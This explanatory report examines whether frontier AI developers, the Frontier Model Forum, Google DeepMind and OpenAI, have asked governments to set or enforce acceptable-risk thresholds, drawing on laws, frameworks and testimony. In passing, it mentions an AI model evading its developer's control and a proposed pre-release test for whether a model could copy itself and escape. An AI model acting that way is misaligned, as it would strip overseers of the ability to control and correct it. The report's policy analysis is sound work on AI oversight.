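# Frontier AI developers' public calls for governments to set risk thresholds

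## What a risk threshold is and who sets it today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before training or releasing a model, each company has to set a limit on how much danger to the public it will accept, such as the chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. Several have said publicly that governments should set this limit. How much they are asking of governments depends on the kind of limit they mean and on whether a government would choose, approve or only enforce it.

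### Risk, capability and compute

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer a template in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, where someone has to set both X and Y.

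In aviation, the regulator sets a numerical risk threshold, and the manufacturer has to find a design that meets it. In a 1988 circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the probability of failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" to one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every twenty years on average.

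Nuclear regulators set similar thresholds. In Britain, they consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Dutch limit also depends on the size of the accident. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the yearly probability may not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower, for 100 deaths. Squaring N reflects a judgement, which no measurement could have supplied, about how much worse one large disaster is than several small ones.

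A capability threshold, by contrast, names something a model can do, and the developer adds safeguards once a model can do it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity, under which a model counts as "High" if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The definition doesn't specify a probability or an amount of damage.

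A compute threshold is even cruder, since it is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers. Koessler and colleagues accept compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, but not as a test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

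Developers and regulators can measure compute easily, but it is a poor guide to harm. They care about risk, but it is the hardest to estimate. Capability is easier to estimate than risk and a better guide to harm than compute. This is the main reason developers rely on it in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they test models for severe risks and decide whether to train or release them. The evaluation organisation METR found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 such policies, a count cited by Anterola and colleagues. A developer can test a model's capabilities, but to estimate risk it would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. Governments hold much of that information.

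A capability threshold does not account for changes in how often people attempt an attack. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 1.5% adds $50 million. If a regulator had capped the added harm at $50 million, the matching capability threshold would be the level of skill that produces that half-point increase. If the number of attempts then doubled, the same model would add $100 million, twice the cap, without becoming any more capable.

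Koessler and colleagues recommend first choosing a risk threshold, then modeling how a capability could lead to harm, and finally setting the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, they say the risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not determine it. In 2024, they found that companies mostly skipped the first step. The companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but seldom how likely that harm was.

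Later reviews suggest that little has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for either part. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), issued in February 2026, has no cyber threshold.

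### Setting, ratifying and enforcing a limit

A government can set, ratify or enforce a risk limit. Setting a limit means choosing how much risk is acceptable, as the FAA did. Ratifying means approving a limit that a company proposed. Enforcing means acting against a company that has exceeded the limit, whoever chose it.

A government agency could enforce a threshold without setting it, or set one without being able to enforce it. An agency with the power to block any model that crosses its developer's own capability threshold would have no say in how much risk the public bears. Another agency might publish a maximum probability of catastrophe but be unable to inspect a model or stop a release. When a company calls for government "authority" or "oversight", readers can't tell from those words alone which role it wants the government to have.

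### Who decides now

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed voluntary commitments. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It was to define them "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Governments therefore have only an advisory role. The companies may express the thresholds as capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which each company sets for itself.

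The European Union has made a similar arrangement one way to comply with its AI Act. Any developer can sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) of the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models, and use it to demonstrate compliance. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to "describe and justify" how it will determine whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. For each risk, it must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. They may also include estimates of risk. Measure 3.4 does require the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

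CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they cannot flexibly adjust it when a release approaches. This constraint is limited, because a signatory may update its framework if it records what it changed and why. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. Officials can then examine the company's reasoning, but Measure 4.1 does not require the company to get their approval before using the tiers.

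California's SB 53, in force as state law after its enactment in September 2025, comes closer to a number. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the definition: a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

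- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set the minimum harm that the law counts as catastrophic. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a "material" risk could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident or a one-in-a-million chance.

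California's SB 53 also leaves the thresholds to the companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with over 10^26 operations must publish a framework, including how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer must comply with its framework or face civil penalties from the state, but it can revise the thresholds if it publishes a justification within 30 days of a material change.

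### The governments' own pledge

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU wrote that they planned to work with companies, academia and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to develop proposals "for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more firmly, as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

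The ministers used the word "severe", while the companies used "intolerable". Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, made the same distinction in the press release, saying that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model and countries would work out where risks become severe. Even if the governments had finished that work, they would have identified only the point at which a danger needs safeguards. The pledge did not cover how much risk may remain after safeguards are in place, which the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure specifies for aircraft.

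They did not finish it at the Paris summit. Transformer's opinion piece *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, made the narrower complaint that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks.

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened a panel on thresholds at the summit, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of them doubted that aviation was a good model, because frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has produced few incidents to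 learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers reported no agreed limit and listed open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

Nearly a year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no single authoritative set of thresholds like those the ministers had described. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) traces what followed Seoul mainly through the companies' frameworks, research on choosing thresholds, and campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

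### Why regulators might have the better claim

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They argue that choosing an acceptable level of risk means weighing possible deaths against possible benefits, deciding how much money and delay a further reduction in risk is worth, and deciding how cautious to be when all of the estimates are unreliable. A company's knowledge of its models gives it no special competence in these questions.

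The developer also has a stake in how much risk is judged acceptable. It collects the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a misused model would be an externality, falling on people who neither own the company nor buy its products. The developer therefore has reason to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues conclude that ideally regulators, "but at least companies", should define the thresholds. They do not treat waiting as neutral, because a company that releases a model without a stated limit has still accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf.

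They also see difficulties for governments. Setting a limit would achieve little without the means to enforce it. A regulator has to check whether companies' risk estimates fall within the limit, and a hard limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. The regulator might need to make its own estimates, which takes expertise and access to the models.

Experts largely agree that companies should not set risk thresholds alone, but many also oppose leaving the decision entirely to governments. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Thresholds set solely by companies scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Having companies set them for now and governments eventually scored −1.03.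 Opposition to thresholds set solely by governments was much milder, with a score of −0.42.

Those answers are compatible with Koessler and colleagues' view if a regulator consults widely and then makes the decision itself, as the US nuclear regulator did after public consultations on its safety goals. Survey respondents disagreed more sharply about whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Those outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08).

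## The Frontier Model Forum and Google DeepMind on who decides acceptable risk

In two papers from 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote that companies cannot decide alone how much AI risk is acceptable, but it did not write that governments should decide. Google DeepMind, whose parent company belongs to the FMF, has since proposed a new American body to test frontier models before release, but it has not asked any government to set the limit on acceptable risk.

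### The FMF's two papers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a short brief from February 2025, compares compute, capability and risk thresholds, and calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". In one sentence on how to choose a risk threshold, the Forum wrote that the choice raises hard questions about "normative tradeoffs" and that a "multilateral discussion" should come first, with "stakeholders" from every stage of the AI lifecycle.

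Normative tradeoffs are choices between values, such as how much extra danger of an engineered epidemic is worth accepting for faster drug discovery. "Multilateral" usually describes talks between governments, but the participants here are "stakeholders". Elsewhere the brief names developers, deployers and regulators as actors in the AI lifecycle, so regulators would presumably take part, but it doesn't give them the final say or specify who would choose the threshold after the discussion. The FMF knew that regulators could set the threshold, because the same passage cites aviation as an industry where they have successfully set acceptable levels of risk.

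The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) states on its last page that the question of what level of frontier AI risk is acceptable involves "societal values, ethical frameworks, and democratic decision-making". It says developers can be open about their thresholds and how they chose them, but that the "ultimate determination" of acceptable tradeoffs requires public discourse, input from diverse stakeholders and "appropriate governance structures to represent collective values and priorities".

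The FMF came closest to naming government with the phrase "democratic decision-making". "Governance structures" could mean a legislature or a regulator, but also an industry standards body or a company panel with some outside members. The passage names no country or agency, proposes no number and sets no date. The report's executive summary is weaker still, because it repeats the call for public discourse and stakeholder input but omits the governance structures. Both versions list acceptable tradeoffs among the areas in which developers "are advancing work", so the companies would keep working out the answer in the meantime.

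The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has consulted outsiders on thresholds, though on a narrower question. Its May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, draws on discussions among member firms and biosafety experts about when a model's biological capabilities call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. That is a question for specialists, unlike the question of how many deaths are acceptable.

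### Why the FMF is cautious about numbers

The FMF's case for caution depends on why a numerical threshold works in aviation. Engineers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check that it meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft crashes only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance of a crash is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per hour. The calculation works because engineers have failure records for each system, know which combinations of failures are fatal and have reason to treat the failures as independent.

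AI developers mostly lack all of this. In the February brief, the FMF cited the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures, and the difficulty of modeling how a technology and a society interact. The June report adds that aviation safety mainly concerns accidents, while AI safety frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse. This makes it less reliable to multiply the failure probabilities of separate safeguards, because an attacker who gets past one may use the same trick on the next. Developers' numerical risk estimates, where they exist, often come from expert opinion.

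Dual use makes a risk limit harder to choose as well as harder to measure. Biological knowledge that helps a laboratory find a drug can also help someone make a weapon, so a safeguard against weapons may also block drug research. A regulator can weigh a nuclear plant's dangers against its one purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, and any limit on its risk is also a decision about which benefits to give up.

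With so little data, a regulator could not check companies' estimates against a limit. That is a good reason not to rely on a number now, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to companies, which face the same gaps in the data whenever they release a model. The FMF did not claim otherwise, and wrote that risk thresholds could be a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available".

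Another problem in the June report suggests a need for a decision-maker above the individual company. A developer can compare its model's risk with a fixed baseline, such as the dangers that existed in 2023, or with the risk from other companies' current models. The FMF said a fixed baseline might be "unsustainable" without industry-wide or international standards, because it would hold back a careful company while less careful ones went ahead. The second baseline, which moves as new models are released, leads to what the FMF calls "risk creep". Suppose each release may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market. Ten releases in a row could add a full percentage point without any company exceeding its limit.

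No single company can cap that total, but a regulator or an agreement among all the developers could. The FMF chose the milder of these two remedies, writing that the problem would benefit from "harmonized practices and approaches across industry".

### The FMF in 2026

The FMF does not appear to have developed the point since. Its *Publications* page lists eight briefs, reports and research updates dated between January and July 2026, on subjects such as AI agents, incident reporting and the copying of models by rivals. None has a title about risk thresholds or who should set them. The June 2025 report is still the most recent paper on its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page.

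The FMF could have named a decision-maker in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he declined to advocate "specific policy measures" and noted that the FMF has a policy against lobbying. That policy may partly explain the FMF's vague wording in 2025. An organisation that does not lobby, and whose six members differ on regulation, is unlikely to endorse a particular agency or bill. It could still have said in general terms that elected governments should choose the limit.

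Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels between companies and government, which he expected to be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch". His advice was about sharing information on threats and does not imply that he opposed a regulator that sets risk limits.

His testimony also shows that one of the FMF's reasons for caution had weakened. Attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations, and relatively unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. Analysts can count such cases when they estimate the risk of cyberattacks, but the cases are little help in estimating the risk of engineered pandemics.

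### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's own *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) lets the company decide what risk is acceptable. It sets capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". Staff test whether a model has reached one, add safeguards if it has, and estimate the remaining risk. For a model that has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company then releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

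The framework does not identify that function. Its one-paragraph governance section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "across all levels of the organization". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomed the update overall but called this section thin and objected that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly said that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and "clear decision authority".

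Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, its framework recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company accepts that states might also want to steal such a model, but thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences may improve. It may also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risks.

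Ten months earlier, the FMF, with Google as a member, had said that society needs public discourse and governance structures for tradeoffs like these. The two positions are compatible, since a company has to decide somehow until such structures exist. But in the framework, Google DeepMind does not describe its decisions as provisional until then, or offer to hand them over.

Google DeepMind's framework gives governments two small roles. The company "may engage" outsiders, including governments, to inform its work. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The framework gives those authorities no power to approve or stop the model's release.

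### Recommendations to the whole industry

The framework addresses some of its safeguards to all frontier developers. Version 2.0, from February 2025, said certain measures "should be understood as recommendations for the industry collectively", in a passage the Frontier Model Forum quotes, and added that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did. Version 3.1 still makes this argument in different words, recommending a minimum security level for each critical capability and saying the recommendations will only be effective if the entire field follows them. For a model that could fully automate the work of one of Google's AI research teams, it recommends the document's highest security level, which it says "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

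Suppose, for example, that four companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of having its model stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 34%. If one company spends heavily and reduces its own chance to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 28%. If all four do so, it falls to about 4%. A company that acts alone therefore bears the full cost of better security while the public remains almost as exposed as before.

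Economists usually treat this kind of problem as a reason for binding rules, because every company gains from the others' precautions and has a reason to skimp on its own. But Google DeepMind's framework proposes neither a law nor a regulator, and an agreement among companies would satisfy its recommendations. Those recommendations also concern safeguards, so a law that made them all mandatory would set how well companies must guard their models but leave each company to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

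### Hassabis's proposals

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has gone further than the framework. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI have "to be international", and that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all need to take part. He had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to a newsletter quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He did not say in either statement who should choose an acceptable level of risk.

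Hassabis made his most detailed proposal in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to establish a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

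In an interview published with the essay, Hassabis told Axios that the body should answer to the US government (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis had already briefed the Trump administration and wanted the body running before the end of the year.

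The essay uses "thresholds" to mean the benchmark scores that determine which models count as "Frontier-class" and so need testing, much as existing laws use compute thresholds. The tests' pass mark would instead set the limit on danger, but Hassabis does not say what result would fail a model, or what probability of what harm the pass mark should represent. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide that.

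Under this plan the standards body would set the limit, and US law would eventually make it binding. The government might also have to approve the limit. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which approves or rejects most of them, and a federal agency could review an AI body's pass marks in the same way. Hassabis asks for federal oversight but does not specify this power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also from July, warned that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on such design choices.

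According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the leading AI companies disagree mainly about whether government should be "the sole final referee". Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Hassabis did not propose that it should be. Near the end of his essay, he writes that some questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he is referring to values, post-scarcity economic models, and meaning and purpose in a world with advanced AI. The passage does not mention acceptable risk. In these statements, neither Google DeepMind nor its chief executive has asked a government to decide how much risk the public should bear.

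### A standards body without the government

Google's plan has since dropped its role for government. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies would proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

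Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, recounts that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. In a Chinese-language account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. On this evidence, Google chose to go ahead without federal oversight, but not because it preferred to regulate itself.

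The new body would write standards for testing models and reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. The working group had not settled whether the new body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already evaluates frontier models. 李 also reports that a person who had worked with the FMF was doubtful, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

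FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could bind only the companies that agreed to its rules, and Stan notes that the plan set out no enforcement powers. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be among the first companies assessed. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them".

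## OpenAI's proposals for federal oversight

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules for frontier AI. Under its proposed federal framework, a government agency would test the most capable models before release, but each developer would decide whether to release its own. In 2023, OpenAI had asked for an agency that could refuse to allow a model's release.

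### The 2023 calls

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a senator asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licence if necessary. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check it against "stated safety thresholds". Altman told another senator that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching general human-level intelligence, not for the models available then.

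Under that plan, the government would have enforced the limits and probably set them too. The limits would have been capability thresholds, not risk thresholds. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman preferred lawmakers to set thresholds by capability rather than by computing power.

Altman's written evidence was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration can mean just telling an agency that a model exists. Safety standards would come from "multi-stakeholder processes" that the government would facilitate, so the government might not have the final say on them.

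Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems far more capable than any human expert. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how widely a developer deployed its system. Governments could control the pace of development by merging the leading projects into one, or the developers, backed by the new authority, could "collectively agree" to limit how much capability grew each year. The three also wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, but said they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

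In May 2025, Altman told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

### How the 2026 blueprint would work

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) is a blueprint for a federal law. It starts from what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," in which states develop similar laws first and Congress then adopts their common elements nationwide. The federal law would be modeled on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

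Each company would first test its own models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for signs that people could lose control of them, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. The company would then add "appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", so it would choose for itself how much risk is acceptable.

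CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, would then examine the most capable models before their public release. Its staff would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. This duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the federal requirements and with their own safety frameworks. Separately, organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds and report to CAISI. These assessments would include models used internally, which an evaluation before public release could miss.

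OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a "recognized safety evaluation", or from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. As worded, the condition requires only that a model undergo an evaluation, not that it do well.

OpenAI also wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their transparency, reporting and safety obligations. It opposes "blanket safe harbors", which would protect developers from all liability. However, it proposes no fines and no standard of care, which would define how careful developers must be to avoid liability.

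Finally, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on subjects such as youth protection and electricity.

### Who would decide on a release

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan's main criticism is that CAISI could not stop a release. OpenAI's text confirms that the agency's role is "not to approve or block deployments" and that developers "remain responsible for deployment decisions".

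A developer that disagreed with CAISI could therefore release its model, publish its reasons and accept the damage to its reputation. If the model then caused severe harm, the developer might also be liable. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because holding a developer liable after a biological attack does not undo the attack. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

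Khan's second objection, to the deadline, is also correct. If CAISI does not finish an evaluation within a period fixed by law, for any reason, the developer may "deploy without penalty". OpenAI does not say how long the period should be. If five developers submitted models at about the same time and CAISI could finish only two evaluations before the deadline, the other three could release their models without any government finding. The requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and Congress could weaken it further by underfunding the agency. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

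Khan also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", though the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on the term. OpenAI lists the kinds of risk it means but doesn't say how much harm or what probability would make one severe. The liability provision also leaves "severe harms" undefined. Congress could fill part of this gap by adopting the minimum harm in SB 53, the California law OpenAI wants to use as a foundation, but that would not settle how likely the harm has to be.

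Under these terms, the government would require companies to test, disclose and submit to audits, but it would neither set a limit on the remaining risk nor approve the limit a company chose. That is compatible with OpenAI's phrase "not private companies acting alone", because a company that hears CAISI's advice before deciding is not acting entirely alone. It is harder to reconcile with the blueprint's call for "representative government" to make decisions about how society manages frontier AI risks. Those decisions surely include whether to release a model that government experts have warned against.

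Companies could also influence what the government counts as dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others on measures of recursive self-improvement, and to receive measurements from them. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves. Khan argues that this might be quicker than building a new industry of private assessors, and that no assessor would then depend on fees from the company under review.

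Khan's other major concern is that Congress could preempt state laws as soon as it passed a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop its evaluations. OpenAI wants preemption once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean either enacted or operating. If enactment is enough, federal disclosure rules could probably replace California's fairly quickly, because Congress has existing laws to copy. The larger loss would be that no state could adopt stricter rules, such as a power to block releases, while CAISI was still developing its evaluations.

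### The argument for measuring first

OpenAI's strongest argument is that institutions have to learn to measure the dangers of frontier AI before they can limit them. It says policymakers lack reliable ways to track recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI first needs staff, secure computers and credibility. The agency would inform decisions about whether safeguards are adequate and how fast AI development should proceed. Elected officials could then set limits with better evidence. If the agency began blocking models based on poor tests, it might stop harmless ones, approve dangerous ones and soon lose its political support.

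Khan also recognises a legitimate value in not having a single government censor decide what a company may release. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, welcomed the blueprint because he thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, would be less likely to become a licensing system.

The need to measure first is a good reason to postpone a numerical risk threshold, but a weaker reason to deny CAISI the power to block a release. This is because, under the blueprint, mandatory evaluations start only when the agency is competent to do them, and even then it could not block a release. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to "take on new responsibilities", but it names no date or level of competence at which Congress should reconsider. A veto also doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For example, the tests Altman proposed in 2023 would have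 had pass marks based on what a model could do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more favourable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He said the blueprint exceeded expectations "a lot" and might be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about catastrophe. He was less troubled than Khan by the missing veto. He argued that if an evaluation produced a sufficiently alarming result, the president and the security agencies would act whether or not the law authorised them to, and the major companies would cooperate.

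That seems plausible for an extreme result, but less so for a moderately worrying one. Suppose CAISI estimated that a model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 0.1% to 0.3%. The president might not intervene, and the developer might sincerely believe that the medical benefits outweighed the risk. A government needs a risk threshold mainly for cases like this, where reasonable people could disagree about the tradeoff.

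Mowshowitz's support was also conditional. He feared that federal officials might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively, which makes it riskier to rely on their informal intervention. He thought fines of a million dollars would be far too small, and fines of a billion probably would not be enough on their own. He also worried that Congress might further weaken already weak state bills, or treat the problem as solved. He would accept preemption of state rules that duplicate the federal ones on audits, safety frameworks and transparency, but was wary of preempting all state rules on frontier risk, because Congress might never act again.

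### OpenAI's statements after the blueprint

At the G7 summit in France on June 17, Altman told world leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to MEXC's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities'* (2026). PYMNTS quoted his proposal for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate. Testing standards specify how to examine a model, but they do not define how much danger is acceptable.

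Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times two weeks later. In an extract in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wrote that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The prospect of losing access would give members a reason to comply. Brookings, the Washington think tank, advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer of common standards, but to involve governments and civil society in writing them and to make them enforceable.

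Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, returned to the American plan in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that democratic governments should make critical decisions, starting with frontier safety, and not leave them "solely" to the companies. Like "acting alone" in the blueprint, "solely" still allows companies a share in the decisions.

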